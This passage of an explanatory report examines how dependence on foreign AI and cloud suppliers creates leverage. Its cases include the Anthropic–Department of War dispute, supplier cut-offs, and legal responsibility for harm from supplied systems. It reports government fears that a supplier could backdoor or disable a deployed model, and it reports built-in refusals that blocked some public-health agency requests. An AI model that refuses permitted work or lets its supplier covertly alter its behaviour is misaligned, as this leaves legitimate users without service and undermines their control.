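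According to Farrell and Newman, a state can gain power from a hub on its territory only if it also has legal authority over the hub, and domestic institutions and norms that let it use that authority. They tested this on the internet and on SWIFT, the Belgian-based system that banks use to send each other payment instructions. These two cases make the theory plausible but don't prove it. American officials obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money after 2001, and in 2012 American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. On the internet, the United States could collect a great deal of data through its companies but had no comparable means of cutting adversaries off.

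AI has similar hubs. A handful of companies design the most advanced chips, own the largest clouds or train the strongest closed models, and most of them are American. A government that uses a hosted American model is exposed to both effects, because US authorities can demand its data and the supplier can close its account. Open-weight models weaken the chokepoint, since nobody can recall weights a government has already downloaded.

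Farrell and Newman wrote about states, but a company does not always want what its government wants. The US government can order a company to drop a customer it would rather keep, and a company can refuse terms the government demands. A ministry that depends on a foreign supplier therefore has to consider how both the company and its government might behave.

### What would a cut-off cost?

A simple estimate multiplies the value of the service per day (*V*) by the share of that value the fallback cannot preserve (1 − *f*) and by the number of days needed to replace the service (*T*).

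Loss = *V* × (1 − *f*) × *T*

Suppose a service is worth $2 million a day, takes 180 days to replace, and has a fallback that preserves 40 percent of its value. A cut-off would cost $2 million × 0.6 × 180, or $216 million. The table shows how preparation changes that cost.

| Preparation | Days to replace | Value the fallback preserves | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing fallback only | 180 | 40% | $216 million |
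| Tested exit plan | 30 | 40% | $36 million |
| Better fallback, no exit plan | 180 | 80% | $72 million |
| Both | 30 | 80% | $12 million |

A tested exit plan means the ministry has a second supplier under contract, keeps its data in a format that supplier can read, and has rehearsed the switch to test the 30-day estimate.

The estimate assumes a steady loss until the replacement is ready. If the replacement took over gradually and evenly during the 180 days, the loss would halve to $108 million. If staff spent the first weeks in confusion, the loss would be higher. The formula also leaves out harm that can't sensibly be priced, such as a missed air-raid warning.

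The result also roughly measures the supplier's leverage. A ministry that cared only about money would concede up to $216 million to avoid the cut-off, but only up to $36 million if it had the exit plan. The plan therefore strengthens the ministry's position in every negotiation, even if the cut-off never happens.

### When is the threat credible?

The supplier gains nothing from the $216 million unless the ministry believes the supplier would carry out its threat to leave. The supplier must have the technical means and the legal right to do so, and Google and Amazon reportedly signed away that right in their contract with Israel. It must also be willing to bear its own losses. Suppose the ministry pays $60 million a year and the supplier threatens to leave unless it gets another $1.2 million. The ministry can reasonably doubt the threat, because the supplier would be giving up $60 million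 a year over a 2 percent price rise.

The same threat is much more credible if the supplier's government backs it. A company that ignores a sanctions order may face prosecution, so it will probably drop a $60 million customer even if it would rather not.

The ministry also has to believe that giving in will end the demands. If it expects a new one every year, it would do better to start leaving the supplier at once.

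Using leverage tends to weaken it, because coercing one customer gives the others a reason to prepare. Farrell and Newman raise the possibility that states will overuse such leverage and that their targets will find ways around it. Suppose the exit plan costs $5 million a year and would save $180 million in a cut-off. It is worth buying if the yearly chance of a cut-off is above 1 in 36. A ministry that puts the chance at 1 in 100 will not buy it. If the ministry then sees the supplier cut off another customer and raises its estimate to 1 in 20, the plan becomes worth buying.

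This restraint protects rich customers more than poor ones. A small state may be unable to afford $5 million a year, and there may be no second supplier that works in its language. It will then stay with its supplier even after the supplier cuts off another customer, knowing that it could also be cut off.

### Nayara, the International Criminal Court and Ukraine

Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, lost access to Microsoft services on 22 July 2025, four days after the European Union sanctioned it. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns about 49 percent of Nayara. The refiner went to the Delhi High Court, saying that Microsoft had blocked it from its own data and products it had paid for. It argued that Microsoft was acting on its own reading of European rules, and that neither American nor Indian law required it to follow them. Microsoft restored the services about a week later and said it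 was talking to the European Union about keeping them running. By then Nayara had moved its email to an Indian provider.

An American supplier cut off an Indian customer because of a European law, so a recipient can be exposed to sanctions from outside its supplier's home state. Both companies agree that the suspension happened, but it is doubtful that the law required it.

What happened at the International Criminal Court is less clear. The United States imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had switched to a Swiss provider. Microsoft denied that it had ever stopped or suspended its services to the court, and said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection"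 of the sanctioned official.

It is unclear from the public statements whether Microsoft or staff at the International Criminal Court closed Khan's account. The report still alarmed other Microsoft customers. Microsoft had promised in April to challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. In October the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the International Criminal Court would replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

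The American pause in support for Ukraine was openly coercive. On 3 March 2025, three days after President Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky argued on camera, the United States paused military aid. On 5 March CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed that the United States had also paused intelligence sharing. On 7 March the satellite company Maxar confirmed that Ukraine had lost access to an American government service that supplied commercial satellite images, many of them Maxar's. Trump's national security adviser said the president would consider lifting the pause if there was progress towards peace negotiations. On 11 March Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States restored both military aid and intelligence sharing.

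The timing suggests that the pressure worked, but Zelensky had already offered on 4 March to return to negotiations, so the effect of the intelligence pause is hard to isolate. Its military effect is also uncertain. Russian troops retook most of the territory Ukraine held in the Kursk region that month, but they had been gaining ground there before the pause.

Ukraine then looked for other sources. In January 2026 President Emmanuel Macron claimed that France was providing two-thirds of Ukraine's intelligence, most of which had come from the United States a year earlier. Outsiders cannot check the figure, and Macron had an incentive to overstate it. But a large shift towards Europe would be a natural response to the pause.

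The three cases involved email, office software, satellite images and intelligence, not frontier AI models, but a ministry can lose access to a hosted model in the same way.

### Does the F-35 have a kill switch?

The pause in support for Ukraine also revived a rumour that the United States could use a *kill switch*, a means of shutting down a delivered system from a distance, to disable the American F-35 fighters that many allied air forces fly. A spokesman for the German defence company Hensoldt told the newspaper Bild that this was more than a rumour. The Pentagon's F-35 office replied that there was no kill switch, and Belgium's chief of defence and the Swiss defence ministry also rejected the claim.

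No publicly known code, document or incident shows a kill switch. The denials cannot prove that there is none, but on the public evidence the claim that one exists is only a suspicion.

There is much better evidence of ordinary dependence. The F-35 uses files of mission data to recognise enemy radars and missiles, and most foreign users rely on laboratories at an American air base in Florida to prepare them. They also rely on an American-run logistics system and a shared pool of spare parts. Without this support, an aircraft could still fly at first, but it would miss more new threats as its data aged, and it would eventually need a part it could not get. The Afghan Air Force lost much of its readiness within weeks of its contractors leaving, without anyone switching its aircraft off.

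The United States has also used its control over deliveries. In 2019 it removed Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying a Russian air-defence system and kept the aircraft already built for Turkey. A government worried about a supplier's leverage would learn more by examining its contracts for updates and parts than by searching for a secret switch that could disable the system.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

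A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War was largely about whether a supplier could disable or alter a model it had delivered. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security work, through Anthropic's partners. That July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

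The Department's acceptable-use policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed work such as analyzing foreign intelligence and conducting offensive cyber operations, but prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Department used the model.

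In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

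Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that the Department had many other vendors, none of whom would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, the Department would either designate the company a *supply chain risk*, a label that lets the Department exclude a supplier, or use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the limits. The court observed that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger, while the second treated it as essential to national security.

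Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave agencies such as the Department six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

### Could Anthropic disable or alter Claude?

The government's case rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael wrote that Anthropic might "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He warned that the Department would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain backdoors. He also complained that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operations, later explaining that its leaders had said the Department would have to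 call them in real time for an exception to either limit.

His doubts grew after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation. Media reports that Anthropic put on the record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Amodei told the Department that the company did not object to the use, and Michael identified no step the company had taken to stop it.

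Anthropic replied that once the Department or a contractor has deployed a model, the company cannot access, alter or shut it down, or see the Department's prompts. A deployed model does not change by itself. Changing it requires a newly trained model, which cloud providers and the Department test before approving it. The government did not rebut this evidence in the district court. It backed away from the claim of backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

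That concession addresses the fear of a sudden shutdown, but a supplier can also influence its customer through how it trains the next version. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and a refusal built into the weights works without a remote connection. In 2025 the commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and nothing on the record suggested malice.

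The Department could reject a new version that refused too much and keep the old one, but the old one would fall behind. The appeals court made this point when it wrote that the Department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". Anthropic's influence was therefore slow and visible in tests, unlike a kill switch. This influence would matter most to a customer with no time to test or no other supplier.

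### Two rulings under two laws

The two designations went to different courts. On 26 March, District Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation before it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judges managing the military's access to AI during a conflict.

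Lin's final ruling on 27 August favored Anthropic on nearly every claim. The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Department on 25 September. The table shows the main differences.

| | District court, August | D.C. Circuit, September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
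| What conduct counts | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | The first two, data extraction and any other way to "manipulate" a product |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The Department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | The later chance to respond was enough |

Lin found that the Department was free to choose another vendor but had no basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. She pointed to an email Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation letter, saying that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government had also since discussed using Anthropic's new Mythos model for sensitive work.

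In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why", as Bot Mutiny reports.

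The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so covers only deliberate and deceptive subversion. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, shares this concern in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). It reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so a definition that broad could apply to many companies besides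 Anthropic.

The two rulings are compatible on the statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, and Congress gave only that court the power to review designations under the 2018 Act. The government had also argued that the two designations differed in legal authority, scope and process, according to MLex (2026).

The two courts' constitutional findings are harder to reconcile, because both concerned the same dispute. They may differ partly because Lin also reviewed Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on any business with military contractors, which the two men had announced with open hostility, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower exclusion. After the two rulings, Claude remained barred from the Department's supply chain, although Lin had found the wider bans unlawful.

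On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Congress could also change the law. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported that a defence bill in July contained language against designating a domestic company for declining contract terms.

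### What a poorer buyer could not have done

The Department held most of the leverage in this dispute, even though Anthropic was the supplier. Anthropic could not shut off the models the Department was using, so the Department could give its units up to 180 days to remove Claude and keep working in the meantime. By contrast, a small ministry that used Claude through an ordinary cloud account could lose access the day its supplier closed the account.

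That ministry would also use the commercial model, which gives Anthropic more control. Its safeguards can detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which cannot change the model's behaviour, and Anthropic cannot see its risk scores. The Department obtained this arrangement because it was a large customer with secrets to protect, and most governments could not demand the same.

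The Department could also turn to competitors. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. For a ministry in a small country, only one supplier may offer a good model in its language, or every supplier may have similar rules. The ministry is also unlikely to have staff who can test each new version before accepting it.

The largest difference is legal. Anthropic is an American company, so Washington could threaten to compel, exclude or prosecute it. Anthropic presented evidence that the designation could cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A foreign ministry could refuse to renew a contract worth perhaps $1 million a year. It could also ban the company from its country's market, but that might have little effect on the company.

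A poorer buyer would therefore probably have had to accept the two limits or go without Claude. The limits might have benefited its citizens, since they restricted surveillance and autonomous killing. But a supplier could use the same imbalance to impose a higher price, or a rule that served only its home government.

### Leverage that stops abuse

Suppliers sometimes use their leverage to try to protect people who have no say in the contract, as Microsoft did when it suspended services to an Israeli intelligence unit and as Anthropic did with its two limits. People whose calls are recorded by a security service cannot cut off the agency's cloud access themselves, and a court may take years to act or never hear of the case. The supplier may be the only outsider able to stop the abuse quickly.

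Hegseth objected that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit's majority took a similar view, writing that the President and the Secretary of War must balance the competing risks. The objection has force because voters cannot remove a company's chief executive, and a company that blocks surveillance this year could use the same power next year to favour one side in a war.

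But a supplier that refuses to provide a tool does not decide what an army does if the army can buy the tool elsewhere. The Department could buy elsewhere, and Amodei offered to help it move to another supplier. The objection is stronger when there is only one possible supplier, because a refusal is then close to a veto. It is weaker when the recipient is also unelected, as Myanmar's military government is.

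The form of the limit also matters. An army can plan around a rule it knew before signing, but during a missile attack it has no time to wait for a company's approval by telephone. To that extent, Michael's complaint about real-time approval was reasonable, although Anthropic had apparently offered the calls as a way to relax its rules.

A cut-off can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. If a supplier closes an interior ministry's whole account to stop illegal surveillance, it may also shut down the system that sends out ambulances. Suspending only the services involved in the abuse avoids much of this harm, but the supplier has to know which services those are.

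A cut-off gives a supplier the same leverage whether its motives are good or bad. Israel's Unit 8200 reportedly backed up its data in advance and lost nothing when Microsoft cut off services. A tested exit plan protects a health ministry from extortion, but it protects an abusive security service just as well from a supplier that objects to the abuse. Suppliers can therefore most easily restrain the weakest recipients, which are also the ones they could most easily exploit.

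## Who is responsible when a supplied system causes harm?

A supplier may have enough leverage to restrain its customer, but the law rarely holds it responsible for what the customer does. When a supplied AI system leads an army to bomb a family home, three parties could be responsible: the state that used the system, the state that supplied it or approved the sale, and the company that made it. International law places the strongest duties on the state that uses the system and weaker ones on the supplying state. Companies are held responsible mainly under national law, which varies widely.

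### The state that uses the system

A state is responsible for what its soldiers, police and officials do, even when they exceed their orders. This rule appears in the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of their content as customary law that binds every state. They contain no general exception for a state that did not understand its equipment. The state is also responsible when an officer acts on a computer's output, because the act is still the officer's.

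A state's knowledge affects its responsibility only where a particular rule makes that knowledge relevant. Under the law of armed conflict, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. They must also call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. An army that takes proper care and still kills civilians has not necessarily broken these rules. But an army that bought a targeting system nobody on its staff could test will struggle to show that it did everything feasible, because it could have kept the old method or had analysts confirm each target from a separate source.

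The articles also excuse a state when an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to meet an obligation. A state cannot use this defence if it accepted the risk of that event. A ministry that signed a contract without inspection rights probably accepted the risk of faults it could not see.

Criminal liability usually requires intent or knowledge, so a soldier who reasonably trusted a wrong identification may not be guilty of a crime. The state can still owe the victim's family compensation, even if no court convicts anyone.

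Human rights law applies in peacetime too. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights bans arbitrary detention and requires officers to tell people why they are being arrested. An officer who knows only that the computer raised an alarm can give little explanation. In *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, Oweke warns that opaque systems for assessing credibility or detecting lies at Europe's borders could lead officials to send asylum seekers back to persecution. He adds that accountability matters most when a government deploys a system, but that many governments at that stage know little about how others developed it.

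In a 2020 British case, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken their duty under equality law by scanning crowds with a face-matching system without ever trying to satisfy themselves that the software was free of racial or sexual bias. The manufacturer would not disclose details of its training data. The court accepted that the company might have understandable commercial reasons, but this did not excuse the police. It said that a public authority could not delegate the duty. The ruling binds only British authorities, but the reasoning would suit any country whose law requires officials to check for discrimination.

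### Legal review of new weapons

Armed forces have a specific duty to check a weapon before they use it. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) covers any state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Because the article covers acquisition, it applies to buyers as well as makers. In 2006 guidance, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) added that a buyer cannot rely on the seller's view of a weapon's legality, or on another state's review.

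Lawyers can judge whether a new bullet is legal largely from its design and the wounds it causes. To judge a targeting system, they also need to know how often it mistakes civilians for soldiers in the places where the army will use it. The recipient may be unable to measure that rate. If a software update changes how the system selects targets, lawyers should review it again.

It is unclear how much software Article 36 covers. Payroll software does not count as a means or method of warfare, but a program that ranks people or buildings as targets probably does, even if an officer approves every strike. A translation tool that summarises intercepted calls is harder to classify, because an army may buy it for office work and later let its summaries influence decisions about whom to attack.

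Enforcement is weak. The protocol created no inspectors, states need not publish their reviews, and only a minority have confirmed that they conduct them. The United States and Israel are not parties to the protocol, although the United States reviews new weapons under its own policy. Article 36 has no provision for a buyer that cannot complete its review. The most natural reading is that the buyer should not use the weapon, because buying a weapon does not establish whether it is lawful.

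### The state that supplies the system

Under Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for helping another state commit a wrongful act if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be wrongful if the helper committed it. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court that hears disputes between states, treated this rule as binding custom in 2007.

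The hardest question is what the assisting state must know or intend. The text of Article 16 mentions only knowledge, but the commission's commentary also requires that the state meant its help to facilitate the wrongful act. On that stricter reading, a state that supplies a targeting system to support an ally's defence could avoid responsibility even if it expected some unlawful strikes. Many lawyers reply that a state that helps despite knowing that an unlawful act is practically certain should not escape responsibility by citing a better motive.

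AI may make a supplier's knowledge of harm easier to prove, because the supplier keeps helping after delivery. A state that ships artillery shells gives its aid once, and what it learns a year later does not change what it knew at the time. But if a state sends monthly updates to a targeting system, and a United Nations inquiry finds that the recipient is using the system to bomb hospitals, every later update is new aid given with that knowledge.

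But Article 16 applies to states, and most AI comes from companies. A company's sale does not count as its government's act unless the government directed or controlled the sale. Lawyers disagree about whether granting an export licence counts as aid. The case that a government has given aid is stronger where it also finances and promotes the deal, as the American export programme offers to do.

Common Article 1 of the four Geneva Conventions requires states to "respect and to ensure respect" for the conventions. The ICRC reads this as a duty to use reasonable influence over other states and to withhold weapons they expect to be used for violations. The United States rejects that reading and accepts only a duty to control its own forces and those acting for it. Under the ICRC's reading, a supplier that ignored an obvious danger would be in breach, even without proof that it knew of a particular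 crime.

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, sets two tests for approving an export. Article 6 forbids a transfer if the state knows that the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. If Article 6 does not forbid the export, Article 7 requires the state to assess whether the arms could be used for serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law. The state must refuse if an "overriding" risk remains after it has considered safeguards. The treaty does not define "overriding", so two governments can reach different decisions on the same evidence. China is a party. The United States, Israel and Turkey signed the treaty but never ratified it, and the United States announced in 2019 that it did not intend to.

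### Arms for Israel in two courts

Nicaragua took Germany to the International Court of Justice in March 2024, alleging that Germany's military and political support helped Israel violate the Genocide Convention and the Geneva Conventions in Gaza. Nicaragua asked for an emergency order to stop German arms exports to Israel. The court refused by 15 votes to 1 on 30 April.

The judges relied heavily on what Germany had recently licensed. By Germany's figures, the value of approved exports had fallen from about €200 million in October 2023 to about €1 million in March 2024, and most licences covered equipment other than "war weapons". The court also refused Germany's request to dismiss the case, and it reminded all states of their duty to avoid the risk that arms they transfer are used to violate the conventions. The order decided only whether an emergency measure was necessary, not whether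 Germany had broken the law.

Germany also objected that Israel was not a party to the case. Since 1954, the ICJ has held that it cannot rule on one state's responsibility if it would first have to judge the conduct of another state that has not agreed to take part. Nearly every claim under Article 16 has this difficulty, because a helper is responsible only if the state it helped did something wrong.

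National courts have more freedom to act. Three Dutch groups, Oxfam Novib, PAX and The Rights Forum, sued the Netherlands over the export of parts for Israel's F-35 fighters from a Dutch warehouse under a general permit from 2016. In February 2024 the Court of Appeal in The Hague found a clear risk that Israel would use the aircraft to commit serious violations of humanitarian law, and ordered the government to stop the exports within seven days.

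In October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the appeal judges should not have assessed the risk themselves, because this was the minister's task. But it gave the minister six weeks to reassess the permit under the correct test, and kept the ban in place until then. So Dutch judges can make a government apply the law to an old permit when the facts have changed, although they cannot replace the minister's assessment of the risk with their own.

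The Dutch case went further than Nicaragua's because the judges could rule on risk without finding Israel guilty of anything. The export permit also gave the groups an official decision to challenge, which they would not otherwise have had.

### Are software and cloud services covered?

The Arms Trade Treaty lists eight categories of conventional arms, including combat aircraft, missiles and small arms. It also covers ammunition, and parts exported in a form that lets a buyer assemble those arms. It does not list software. The table shows roughly how the rules apply to different forms of AI.

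| Rule | Software inside a listed weapon | Separate military software | General-purpose cloud service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 16 | Covered, if the state gave the aid and knew the circumstances | The same | The same, though the state's own part may be hard to show |
| Common Article 1, on the ICRC's reading | Covered | Covered | Probably covered, if the state could influence the supply |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Covered as part of the weapon | Mostly outside | Outside |
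| EU arms export rules | Covered | Covered if specially designed for certain military uses | Usually outside |

EU law partly addresses this gap for surveillance technology. Under a 2021 regulation, a company may need a licence to export even unlisted surveillance technology if the authorities tell it that the buyer may use the goods for internal repression or serious human rights violations. A company that learns of such a purpose through its own checks must report it. The rule works best when a product has one obvious function, such as intercepting phone calls. It is harder to apply to a language model, which can summarise those calls but also do routine office work such as answering letters from pensioners.

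Cloud services fit export law badly because nothing has to leave the country. Sending a file of model weights abroad is normally an export, but letting a foreign ministry query a model on a server at home may not be, depending on the country and the technology. Unit 8200's recordings were reportedly stored on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, and no weapon had left the country. The Rights Forum, one of the groups that sued over F-35 parts, took its complaint about those servers to the data protection authority. That choice makes sense because data protection law clearly covers stored personal information, while export law may not cover the service.

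### What the company owes

Under the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, every company should look for harm connected with its business and act on what it finds. A company that causes or contributes to harm should stop and help repair the damage. If its product is only linked to harm by a customer, the company should use its influence to reduce the harm, and consider ending the relationship if it has no influence.

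For AI, the difference between contributing to harm and being linked to it can be very small. A company that sells a standard translation service may only be linked to an unlawful strike. If its engineers adapt the service to rank targets, the company has probably contributed to it. But the principles are not binding law, so a victim cannot sue a company for ignoring them.

The EU's binding AI Act of 2024 divides the duties for each high-risk system between its provider and its deployer. The *provider*, which develops the system and sells it under its own name, must manage risks, test accuracy, document the system, supply instructions and design it so that people can oversee it. The *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee it and keep the logs it controls. If the deployer has reason to think the system is dangerous,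 it must suspend use and tell the provider. Most AI for assessing migrants and asylum claims counts as high-risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of these duties, which were due to apply from August 2026.

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) criticised an earlier draft of the EU's AI Act. Under that draft, a customer that used an AI service for a purpose its provider had not intended could have become responsible for how others had trained and tested the model. The customer could not have met that duty because it had no access to the training, and the company that did the training would no longer have been responsible for it. The final Act still moves the provider's duties to a customer that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. But it now requires the original provider to cooperate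 and hand over the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change.

Two limits make the Act much less useful for the transfers discussed here. First, it does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The supplier of an army's targeting system therefore has no duties under the Act, although the supplier of a tool for screening job applicants has many. Second, the Act regulates the European market. If a French company sells a system only to a ministry in Africa, and nobody uses its results in the EU, the provider's duties probably do not apply.

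### WhatsApp against NSO

WhatsApp, another technology company, won the clearest court victory over a surveillance supplier. It sued NSO Group, the maker of Pegasus spyware, in California in 2019. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial* (2025), NSO reverse-engineered WhatsApp's code and built a modified version of the app, which it used to install Pegasus on phones through WhatsApp's servers. NSO redesigned its software each time WhatsApp blocked a method of installation. The spyware had about 1,400 targets.

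NSO said publicly that only its government clients operated the system. A spokesperson, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, said the company had no access to the intelligence that clients gathered. WhatsApp cited sworn testimony from NSO's own executives to argue that the clients' role was "minimal". The Record reports that a client entered a phone number and pressed a button, and the system NSO designed did the rest. NSO and WhatsApp could both be partly right, because a client can choose the victim while the supplier performs the break-in.

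Judge Phyllis Hamilton found NSO liable under federal and Californian hacking laws and for breach of contract. A jury then awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167,254,000 in punitive damages. Hamilton cut the punitive damages to about $4 million (CyberScoop, *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*). The final judgment was for $4,447,190 (Mealey's, *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit*, 2025), ten times the compensation.

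Judge Hamilton's permanent injunction against NSO may matter more than the damages. It bars NSO from using WhatsApp's platform and requires it to delete the related code. NSO argued that such an order could put it out of business. But the injunction does not cover NSO's government customers, because none of them was a party to the case. Hamilton also kept evidence of the victims' identities and occupations from the jury, and in deciding on the injunction, she treated them as 1,400 people about whom the court knew nothing. The case established that a supplier can be liable for breaking into another company's servers, but not that it is liable for what its clients do with the results.

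Proving a breach of the injunction has been difficult. In 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, citing 23 new accounts that it said resembled earlier NSO testing. She refused in October because the evidence was not clear and convincing, according to Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*. WhatsApp had withheld details of how it found the accounts because it feared they would help spyware makers avoid detection. Hamilton called this a "calculated risk". An AI supplier that detected misuse of its models would also have to choose between disclosing its detection methods and risking having too little evidence to prove its case.

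NSO has appealed the liability findings, the injunction and the damages, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group*. MLex's *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation* (2026) reported that the parties were still filing arguments in August.

### Victims who sued suppliers

People harmed by surveillance have done worse in American courts than WhatsApp. Journalists at El Faro, a Salvadoran news site, sued NSO in 2022 after someone had used Pegasus against them at least 226 times. They wanted the court to make NSO delete their data and name the client. On 30 September 2026 a judge dismissed the case because they had not shown that a Californian court had jurisdiction (Smalley, 2026, *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus*). The journalists plan to appeal, their lawyers said in the Knight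 First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*. WhatsApp had complained of the same product, but it is an American company and NSO had used its servers.

Members of the religious movement Falun Gong sued the American company Cisco, alleging that it had developed surveillance technology that let China identify, detain and torture them. They relied on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets federal courts hear foreigners' claims over violations of international law, and on the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. A trial court dismissed the case in 2014, and an appeals court revived most of it in 2023.

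The US Supreme Court ended these claims on 23 June 2026 in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026). Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for six justices that courts may not create new rights to sue under the 1789 statute, because that power belongs to Congress and such cases almost always affect foreign policy. The court also held that the 1991 Act does not cover those who aid torture. The Act lets victims sue anyone who "subjects" a person to torture, and the majority read this as requiring a closer causal link than assistance.

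The three liberal justices dissented on the Alien Tort Statute (ATS), and Sonia Sotomayor alone dissented on the Torture Victim Protection Act (TVPA), according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win*. Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Further Limits Liability Under the ATS and TVPA* notes that three historical claims survive under the ATS: piracy, attacks on ambassadors and violations of safe passage. None of these would help a person whom the police used exported software to find.

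The ruling settles who may sue. It does not clear Cisco of the allegations, because the case never went to trial. Congress could pass a law that lets victims sue suppliers, and some victims may still try ordinary negligence claims in state courts.

A court often has to judge an absent government before it can decide whether a state or company accused of helping that government is liable. Israel's absence raised this objection in Nicaragua's case, and a similar one arose in the claim against Cisco. When the appeals court revived that claim, one dissenting judge pointed out that holding the company liable would require finding that the Chinese authorities had violated international law, and she feared the effect on relations with China.

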